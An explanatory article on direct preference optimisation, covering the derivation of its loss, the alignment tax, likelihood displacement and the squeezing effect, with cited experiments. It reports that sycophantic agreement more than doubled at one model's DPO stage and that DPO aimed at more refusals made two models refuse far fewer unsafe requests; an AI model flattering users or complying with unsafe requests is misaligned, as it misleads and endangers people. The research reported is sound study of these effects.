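# Preserving a model's earlier behaviour during direct preference optimisation

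## The training stages and the behaviour at stake

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a judge has marked as better. Developers usually apply it late in training, to a model that already writes fluently and follows instructions. It makes people like the model's answers more, but it can also make the model worse at things it did well before. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, list the usual complaints about preference training: lower scores on public benchmarks, much longer answers, and unexpected switches between languages. Researchers working on preserving earlier behaviour try to get the better-liked answers with less of this damage.

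### Three stages of training

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Pre-training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, to fit a very large body of general text. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage, but a model with only this training does not consistently answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pre-trained model. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began.

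Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of prompts, each paired with a demonstration of a good response. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations by hired contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Current pipelines use millions of examples, many of them written by other models. Lambert summarises SFT as teaching formatting and the basis of instruction-following.

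Preference training comes next. It uses comparisons between responses, which suit qualities that people can recognise more easily than they can demonstrate. Lambert says it mostly changes style, with a smaller gain in capabilities. The original version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a network that predicts which response a person would prefer. They then use a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to train the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward. The effect on users can be large. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a pre-trained model with over a hundred times as many parameters. DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Some pipelines follow DPO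 with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

The contrast between chosen and rejected responses can improve a model when SFT on the chosen responses alone, though simpler, does not. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a family of open models, further SFT on the chosen responses alone lowered the model's score on every evaluation task, while DPO on the same data, with the rejected responses included, improved the model.

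### From a reward to the DPO loss

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model gives that response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$. The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model at the start of preference training, normally the SFT model. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number for how good the response is. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the objective that RLHF already used:

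$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and over responses that the policy itself generates. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

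$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero when the two agree on every response, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the reference makes unlikely. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and because the policy may otherwise collapse onto a few high-reward answers. The objective therefore already helps, in part, to preserve the model's earlier behaviour.

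Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, which makes it possible to combine them. For a single prompt the objective equals

$$-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_r\big]+\beta\log Z(x),\qquad \pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $\pi_r$ sum to one. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence cannot fall below zero, so the best possible policy is $\pi_r$ itself. In words, it is the reference model with its probabilities tilted towards high reward, gently if $\beta$ is large and steeply if $\beta$ is small.

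This solution is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues get round that by solving for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

They combine this with the Bradley–Terry model of choice, under which a judge prefers the chosen response $y_w$ to the rejected response $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Only the difference of the two rewards matters. Since both responses answer the same prompt, $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. Putting the trainable policy in place of $\pi_r$, and asking it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss:

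$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(m_\theta)\big],\qquad m_\theta=\beta\,\big(h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big),\qquad h_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The average now runs over the recorded preference pairs. The log-ratio $h_\theta(x,y)$ measures how much more or less likely the response has become since training began. Multiplied by $\beta$, it serves as an implicit reward, so no separate reward model is necessary. The margin $m_\theta$ is the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses in a pair.

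At the first step the policy and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2\approx0.693$. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta=0.1$, the margin becomes $0.1\times(\log 2+\log 2)\approx0.139$ and the loss falls to about 0.626. The loss depends only on the margin, so it can also fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, which researchers call likelihood displacement.

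### Three senses of "earlier behaviour"

Forgetting can mean the loss of at least three different properties of a model, and a remedy for one loss may not help with another. Papers on this subject often treat forgetting as a single problem.

The most familiar behaviours at stake are the pre-trained model's abilities, such as factual knowledge, reading comprehension and translation, which benchmarks with checkable answers can measure. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) use "forgetting" to mean the loss of these abilities. They found a pronounced loss when they applied RLHF to OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model.

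SFT adds abilities and habits, such as keeping to a required format or holding to a correct answer when the user disagrees. Preference training can change these without clearly affecting the results of a knowledge test. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement (siding with the user for the sake of agreeing) more than doubled at the DPO stage of the Olmo 3 7B pipeline and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. The size of the change depended on which preference pairs were used.

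The output distribution, which is how the model spreads probability over possible answers, is also at stake. One aspect is confidence. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it assigns 80% probability, and *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites earlier work in which calibration got worse across the tuning stages. Another aspect is diversity. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from successive Olmo 3 checkpoints on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage, in percentage points of the pre-trained model's diversity.

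| Olmo 3 line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (trained to reason step by step) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (trained to answer directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Some of this narrowing is welcome, since a model that stops giving wrong answers will also give fewer different answers. The welcome share varies by task. Karouzos and colleagues attribute only 38% of the drop in diversity to narrowing among correct answers on MBPP, a set of Python problems, compared with 83% on IFEval, a test of following explicit formatting instructions.

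The table also shows why the choice of what to preserve matters. Most methods for DPO protect the SFT model, because it is the reference in the loss and its weights are available. But the SFT model already differs from the pre-trained one. Holding the Think model exactly at its SFT state throughout DPO would have prevented the loss of 4 points of diversity, but would not have recovered the 62 already lost before DPO.

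A parameter difference $\tau$ is one model's weights minus those of the model it was trained from. For SFT, this is $\tau_r=\theta_r-\theta_b$, where $\theta_b$ are the pre-trained model's weights and $\theta_r$ are the SFT model's weights. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured such differences in several released model families. SFT changed the weights by about 15% of their norm (their overall length as a vector), and DPO changed them by 0.01% to 0.1%.

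DPO makes tiny changes to a model's weights, but in directions to which its outputs are very sensitive. Shiromani calculated how far the weight change from each training stage shifts the model's next-token probabilities, compared with a random change of the same size. The shift was about 5 times as large for SFT and roughly 400 to 23,000 times as large for DPO. Distance in weight space is therefore a poor guide to how much behaviour has survived.

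However, DPO does not greatly affect the results of every behavioural test. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that OLMo-2-7B's failures on a recall test fell from 194 in 400 to 58 after SFT, then to 49 after DPO. SFT therefore produced almost all of the improvement in recall, and DPO preserved it.

### The alignment tax

Such losses are usually called the alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The term was broader then, and EA Forum's *alignment tax* page still defines it as any additional cost of making an AI system aligned, relative to an unaligned one. The narrower sense that matters for DPO is the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour that preference training causes.

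That narrower use developed in 2021 and 2022. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) raised the worry that aligned models might perform worse than raw ones, and tested it using a long prompt of example conversations, without RLHF. With the prompt, small models wrote worse code, while models of 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better code. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found much the same pattern with RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Small models showed "severe 'alignment taxes'", while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when tested without worked examples and performed about as well as before when given some.

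Ouyang and colleagues reported a less comfortable result. After RLHF, their models did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and French-to-English translation. Their remedy was to mix some pre-training back in. At each update the model also trained on ordinary text, so that the full objective became

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(u)\big]$$

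where $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the SFT model, $u$ is a passage from the pre-training data and $\gamma$ sets the weight of that data. They called this variant PPO-ptx. It reduced the losses on every dataset and overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, with little change in labellers' preferences, though it still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

Raising $\beta$, the coefficient of the KL penalty, was a simpler alternative, but it reduced reward significantly and never fully restored scores on DROP and SQuAD. Measuring the penalty from GPT-3 instead of the SFT model made little difference. This is early evidence that strengthening the penalty for departing from the reference model preserves earlier behaviour less well than training on that behaviour directly. The DPO loss includes $\beta$ but has no equivalent of the $\gamma$ term. Adding one is not always practical because, as Lu and colleagues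 point out, the data from earlier stages is often private to the company that trained the model.

It is debatable how far the InstructGPT performance losses generalise. Both teams tested on HellaSwag, where Ouyang and colleagues saw a loss from RLHF but Bai and colleagues' largest model improved. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the InstructGPT evidence as specific to one recipe, one class of model and one set of tests. That seems right, so a performance loss measured on one model should not be assumed to apply to another without checking.

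The measured tax depends on the baseline, so that needs checking too. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as $\Phi(\theta_b)-\Phi(\theta)$, where $\Phi$ is the score on a general evaluation suite, $\theta_b$ is the baseline model and $\theta$ is the model after all its tuning. Suppose SFT raises a score from 50 to 60 and DPO lowers it to 56. The tax is −6 when measured against the pre-trained model, which looks like a gain, but 4 when measured against the SFT model. The SFT baseline is better for judging DPO methods because it isolates the effect of DPO. Retention therefore means how much of the starting model's abilities and behaviour survives preference training.

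Reward gain is improvement on measures of preference, and the two standard measures are MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which has 80 multi-turn questions. GPT-4 grades each reply from 1 to 10, and the score is the average (*GATEAU*, 2024). In AlpacaEval, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's own, and the result is reported as a win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version that uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both sets of answers were equally long.

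Correcting win rates for length matters because preference training tends to lengthen answers. GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending only on whether it was told to be concise or detailed. With the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. An uncorrected gain after DPO may therefore come partly from longer answers.

There is often a trade-off between reward gain and retention. When Lu and colleagues varied $\beta$ in DPO, larger values raised the average benchmark score but lowered MT-Bench and AlpacaEval scores, while smaller values made the model lose some of its basic abilities. They found a similar trade-off when they blended the finished model's weights with those of the SFT model, the simplest form of weight merging. Benchmark scores recovered, but preference scores dropped.

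## Why the DPO loss lets a model drift

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so two policies with the same margin on every training pair have the same loss, even if only one has kept the starting model's behaviour.

### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives each response in a pair a log-probability of −100. The table shows two policies that training could produce from this starting point.

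| | Chosen response | Rejected response | Gap in log-ratios | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Policy A | −95 | −145 | 5 − (−45) = 50 | 5 | 0.0067 |
| Policy B | −110 | −160 | −10 − (−60) = 50 | 5 | 0.0067 |

Policy A makes the chosen response about 150 times as likely as it was originally, while policy B makes it about 22,000 times less likely ($e^{10}\approx22{,}026$). The loss is the same for both policies, although most people would call A a success and B a failure.

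Probabilities over all possible responses sum to one, so when both responses in a pair become less likely, some other responses must become more likely. The loss has no term for these other responses. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that the lost probability then goes to out-of-distribution responses, which are unlike those in the training data.

They also argue that the rejected response dominates the loss. A log-probability cannot rise above zero, so the chosen response can add only a limited amount to the margin, whereas the rejected response's log-probability can fall without limit. In their illustration, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Making the chosen response certain would add only $\log(1/0.4)\approx0.92$ to the margin. Cutting the rejected response's probability to 0.001 adds 4.6, and further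 cuts add more. The loss therefore approaches its minimum as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, almost regardless of what happens to the chosen one. The imbalance is smaller for long answers, because a chosen response whose log-probability starts at −100 can rise a long way, though still no higher than zero.

### What a training step does

The gradient of the loss gives the direction of each update:

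$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)\,(g_w-g_l)\big]$$

Here $g_w$ is the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to the weights, and $g_l$ is the same for the rejected response. Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, so each step pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected response's down. Both pushes have the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)$. The factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards assign to the wrong preference. It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.0067 when the margin reaches 5. Pairs the policy already separates well therefore have little further influence, and training concentrates on those it still gets wrong.

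The reference model affects the gradient only through this weight. Because the weight is always positive, it can shrink the update from a single pair but never reverse it. The gradient of an explicit KL penalty, by contrast, can pull a policy back after it has moved too far.

In DPO, β mainly changes how soon the updates shrink. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) explains how its effect depends on the margin. While the margin is negative, a larger β strengthens the update, so the policy catches up with the reference sooner. Once the margin is well above zero, a larger β weakens the update. In the example above, with a log-ratio gap of 50, the weight at β = 0.1 is about 0.0007. At β = 0.5, the margin would be 25 and the weight less than 10⁻¹¹, so training on that pair would in practice have stopped long before the gap reached 50.

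Equal weights on the push toward the chosen response and the push against the rejected one do not guarantee equal effects. A model computes a score, or logit, for every token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability. The push on a chosen token that is already likely is therefore weak, while the push against an unlikely rejected token has nearly full strength. This push on the logit stays bounded. Cho and colleagues claim that the gradient grows without bound as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, which is true of the gradient with respect to the probability, but training changes the probability by changing weights and, through them, logits.

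### Why β only weakly limits drift

The RLHF objective includes a KL penalty scaled by β. DPO has the same optimal policy as this objective if the preference data cover every response and the rewards that explain the preferences are finite. Real preference data usually violate both conditions.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, examined the problem of infinite rewards. Suppose many judges compare the same two responses, and a share $p$ of them prefer the first. The average loss on this pair is

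$$-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

which is lowest at $m=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If 80% of judges prefer the first response, the best margin is $\log4\approx1.39$. The gap in log-ratios is this number divided by β, so it is 13.9 when β is 0.1 and 1.39 when β is 1. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference, as intended.

If all the judges prefer the first response, $p$ is 1 and a larger margin always lowers the loss. The optimum therefore gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β.

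Unanimous preferences are common because datasets contain few judgements per pair. A single judgement is always unanimous. If 80% of judges would prefer one response, three judges would all pick it about half the time ($0.8^3\approx0.51$), and the data would then look the same as if everyone preferred it.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this in a toy experiment with three possible responses. The dataset contained each pair once, with consistent rankings. After 18,000 updates, DPO had put essentially all the probability on the top-ranked response at every value of β they tried.

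Ordinary RLHF uses the same kind of data but has some accidental protection against drift. Fitting unanimous preferences perfectly would require infinite rewards there too, but in practice a reward model stops well short of that, partly because developers regularise it. The language model then trains on finite rewards, so the KL penalty can still restrain it. DPO has no separate reward model and therefore lacks this protection. The paper's remedy is a loss called IPO, which gives the margin a finite target.

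The other problem is coverage. RLHF averages its KL penalty over responses that the policy itself generates, so a response that becomes common also becomes a larger part of the penalty. Standard DPO never samples from the policy during training. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses that are equally likely under the reference, in which the data compare only the first two. A loss on this data can determine the ratio between those two but not the probability of the third. If the best ratio is 4 to 1, the following policies all have the same loss:

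| | First response | Second response | Third response (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy C | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Policy D | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Policy E | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that many different policies can minimise the DPO loss. If one policy minimises it, so does any policy made by scaling down the first policy's probabilities for all the responses in the data by a common factor and distributing the remaining probability among other responses in any way. For a language model, nearly all possible responses are outside the data, including most of what the SFT model would have written.

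These results describe DPO run to convergence, but developers normally stop long before that, so β can still help in practice. Lu and colleagues' benchmark results support this. However, β works mainly by making each pair's influence on training fade earlier, and it does not limit how far the model drifts on responses that are missing from the data.

### Likelihood displacement

The loss permits policy B, but training will not necessarily produce it. Several groups have, however, seen likelihood displacement during DPO. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) coined the term and calls displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

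Earlier explanations were limited model capacity, interference between many training examples, or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues removed as many of these complications as they could. They ran DPO on a single prompt at a time, each a question about whether the model agrees with a statement, and used one-token answers. The table gives the chosen token's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

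| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | "yes" and other variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes and its variants, a variant of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" and other variants of Yes |
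| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, variants of Sure |

When the chosen and rejected answers had opposite meanings, the probability moved to other spellings of the chosen answer, which is harmless. When they had similar meanings, much of it could move to answers that meant the opposite. This displacement also occurred in models that had skipped SFT and in models trained with the IPO loss instead of the DPO loss.

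The explanation lies in how a model represents text. It turns everything written so far into a vector, the hidden embedding $\mathbf{e}$. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary also has a vector of its own, the unembedding $\mathbf{u}_z$, and the token's logit is the inner product $\langle\mathbf{u}_z,\mathbf{e}\rangle$. For a pair of one-token responses, the softmax denominator cancels and

$$\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)=\langle\mathbf{u}_{w}-\mathbf{u}_{l},\,\mathbf{e}\rangle$$

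Training increases this gap by moving the hidden embedding in the direction $\mathbf{u}_w-\mathbf{u}_l$, which changes the logit of every token $z$ in proportion to $\langle\mathbf{u}_z,\mathbf{u}_w-\mathbf{u}_l\rangle$. If the chosen and rejected tokens have similar vectors, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen token's meaning.

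Suppose, for example, that the vectors for No and Never differ in only one direction, along which Never is at −2, No at −1 and Yes at +1. Moving from Never towards No is then also moving towards Yes. A step of size 1 changes the logits of Never, No and Yes by −2, −1 and +1. If their probabilities were 5%, 85% and 10% before the step, they are about 1%, 53% and 46% after it. The step raises the probability of No relative to that of Never, as the loss requires, but it raises the probability of Yes far more.

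Training also changes the token vectors. The chosen response's own vector moves towards the hidden embedding, which raises its logit. The probability of the chosen response rises or falls depending on which effect is larger.

### Finding the pairs responsible

Longer responses have a hidden embedding at every token position, and training at one position affects predictions at others. The effect is large when the hidden embeddings at the two positions have a large inner product. If the rejected response has hidden embeddings close to those of the chosen response, lowering the probability of its tokens can also lower the probability of the chosen ones.

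Razin and colleagues turned this analysis into a number, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $\mathbf{H}_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $\mathbf{H}_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle\mathbf{H}_w,\mathbf{H}_l\rangle-\|\mathbf{H}_w\|^2$$

The first term measures how strongly the rejected response's hidden embeddings overlap with the chosen response's. The second subtracts the chosen response's overlap with itself, which represents how much the chosen response gains from the part of the update that raises its own probability. A higher score predicts more displacement. The exact result gives each pair of positions its own coefficient, but the score simplifies this by setting them all to one, because the coefficients were mostly positive in real models.

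To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two standard preference datasets and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the higher a subset's CHES scores, the more the chosen responses' log-probabilities fell, without exception. For the lowest-scoring subsets, they rose. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict these changes. So two responses can share most of their words without causing displacement, and a check for near-duplicate text would miss many of the pairs that do cause it.

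Pairs with high CHES scores often have a rejected response longer than the chosen one, because nearly all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive and a longer response adds more of them. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalised score when selecting data. The theory behind CHES is also simplified, because it treats hidden embeddings as free parameters rather than outputs of the network and predicts only the immediate direction of change.

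### Training to refuse, with fewer refusals

Razin and colleagues' most worrying experiment tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test set of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a separate reward model broke ties.

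DPO reduced Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain these drops, because the data contained only unsafe requests and training rewarded only refusal.

The refusal rate probably fell because so many pairs contained two responses of the same type. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so most of the training raised the probability of one refusal and lowered that of a similar one, as in the No and Never example. These same-type pairs also had the highest CHES scores. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, the refusal rate fell about as much as with the full dataset, and the same happened with pairs of two non-refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES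 scores prevented the fall.

These data were on-policy, meaning they were sampled from the models themselves. On-policy sampling does not prevent displacement, though it has other advantages for DPO. Sampling from a model that already behaves well tends to produce these pairs of near-equivalent responses.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland trained small models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the probabilities of many responses besides the chosen and rejected ones, including paraphrases of both, answers to other questions, and random sentences. All of these eventually became less likely during DPO, so they investigated which outputs had become more likely.

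Their answer starts with what happens when training pushes down one token $y_l$. If a step has size $\eta$, the softmax gives these changes in the logits $s$:

$$\Delta s_{l}=-\eta\,(1-\pi_l),\qquad \Delta s_i=+\eta\,\pi_i\quad\text{for every other token } i$$

Every other token's logit rises in proportion to the probability it already has, so the most likely token's logit rises most. After the softmax rescales the probabilities to sum to one, that token's probability has always increased, while tokens with small probabilities have usually become less likely, even though their logits rose slightly. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, because probability is squeezed into the token that was already most likely.

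The effect is strongest when the model's predictions are already concentrated and the rejected token is unlikely. The table shows such a case with four tokens and a step size of 1. The last column also includes DPO's upward push on the chosen token.

| Token | Before | After pushing the rejected token down | After both pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's favourite | 90% | 95.7% | 82.1% |
| Chosen | 6% | 2.8% | 14.9% |
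| Unrelated | 3% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

With the downward push alone, the rejected token loses less than one percentage point, but the favourite gains almost six. Most of that gain comes from the chosen and unrelated tokens. If all four tokens had started at 25%, the same push would have raised the other three equally, to just under 30% each.

To see where the lost probability went, Ren and Sutherland tracked the most likely token at each position. Over eight epochs (passes through the data) of DPO, the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63. The most likely tokens need not form a good answer, and this growing concentration of probability may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training. More SFT before DPO made the other responses lose probability faster, as expected from this account, since SFT makes predictions more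 concentrated.

They also tested a counterintuitive prediction: if the damage comes from pushing down unlikely responses, making the rejected responses more likely before DPO should help. They ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, then ordinary DPO. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons with the standard one. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude, and responses other than the most likely one had lost less probability.

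*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the account to models that take images as well as text. It traces the squeezing effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already considers implausible. The factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ should shrink the updates from such pairs, but the paper finds that it often does not shrink them enough. One possible reason is that the margin measures change since the start of training, so a rejected response that was already implausible still begins with a factor of 0.5, the same as a plausible one.

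### What each account explains

Razin and colleagues object that squeezing alone cannot explain why chosen responses become less likely. Ren and Sutherland's derivation uses a linear model with one-token responses and a fixed hidden embedding, and considers only the downward push. In the same model, the upward push adds $\eta(1-\pi_w)$ to the chosen token's logit and subtracts $\eta\pi_i$ from every other token's. When these changes are added to the ones above, the terms that depend on the probabilities cancel, leaving $+\eta$ for the chosen token, $-\eta$ for the rejected one and zero for the rest. The chosen token's probability therefore cannot fall, and in the table it more than doubles.

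The objection is correct for that setting. Ren and Sutherland accept that the pushes cancel when both responses share the same context, but reply that the contexts usually differ. Two long answers to the same prompt may diverge after a few words, and the model then predicts their tokens from different preceding text. The upward push at one position no longer cancels the downward push at another, and squeezing can dominate. They leave a full analysis of the interaction to future work.

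The two accounts are therefore compatible, but they explain different things. Changes in the hidden embeddings explain why displacement can occur even with a single prompt and one-token answers, where squeezing cannot be the cause. They also explain which training pairs contribute most to displacement, and there is good experimental support for using CHES to identify those pairs. Squeezing better explains what happens over long training on responses from other models, when nearly every token except the model's most probable ones loses probability. Neither account can yet predict which full-length responses will gain probability. Razin and colleagues derive a formula for this, but the signs of its coefficients are hard to determine for an arbitrary response.

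### Spillover between responses

Real datasets contain thousands of pairs, so the update for one pair also changes the probabilities of responses to other prompts. To study this, Kim and colleagues first worked out what would happen without such interference. In that case, a gradient step makes a response more likely if it wins more often in the data than the policy's implicit rewards predict, and less likely if it wins less often. A response that never appears in the data does not change. At the start of training, those rewards predict a win rate of one half, so a response that won its only comparison should become more likely.

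When Kim and colleagues trained a model for one step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and unrelated responses barely changed. But a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely, although it was not in the data. When they instead trained for one step on a batch of pairs, many of the chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this to the same spillover between responses with similar meanings. If a chosen response resembles the rejected answers to other prompts, the updates against those answers can lower its probability more than its own update raises it.

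Ren and Sutherland's measurements fit this explanation. Paraphrases of rejected responses lost probability faster than paraphrases of chosen ones, although neither kind was in the training data. DPO relies on this spillover to generalise beyond the exact responses in its data, which is how a few thousand preference pairs can improve answers to new questions. The same spillover can damage behaviour that the pairs don't cover.

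There is still reason to keep the rejected responses in DPO. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO gradient into a positive part, from the chosen responses, and a negative part, from the rejected ones. On data like the training set, the positive part accounted for most of the change in the model, and the negative part had no clear effect on the direction of that change. On different kinds of data, the negative part affected the outcome later in training. The paper suggests that the negative part may help DPO generalise better than SFT. That would fit the Olmo 3 result, where DPO beat further SFT on the same data.

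### Harmless and harmful displacement

The chosen responses can become less probable without the model getting worse. Under policy B, their probability fell by a factor of 22,000, which over a 200-token answer makes each token about 5% less likely on average. The model might have come to favour other good ways of saying the same thing. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in that setting.

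The risk is greater when few answers are acceptable. A mathematics problem may have one correct result, so almost any probability that a correct solution loses goes to a wrong one. An open-ended request for advice has many good answers, so losing one wording matters much less. Razin and colleagues suggest that the falls in mathematics and reasoning scores that others have reported after DPO are examples of catastrophic displacement.

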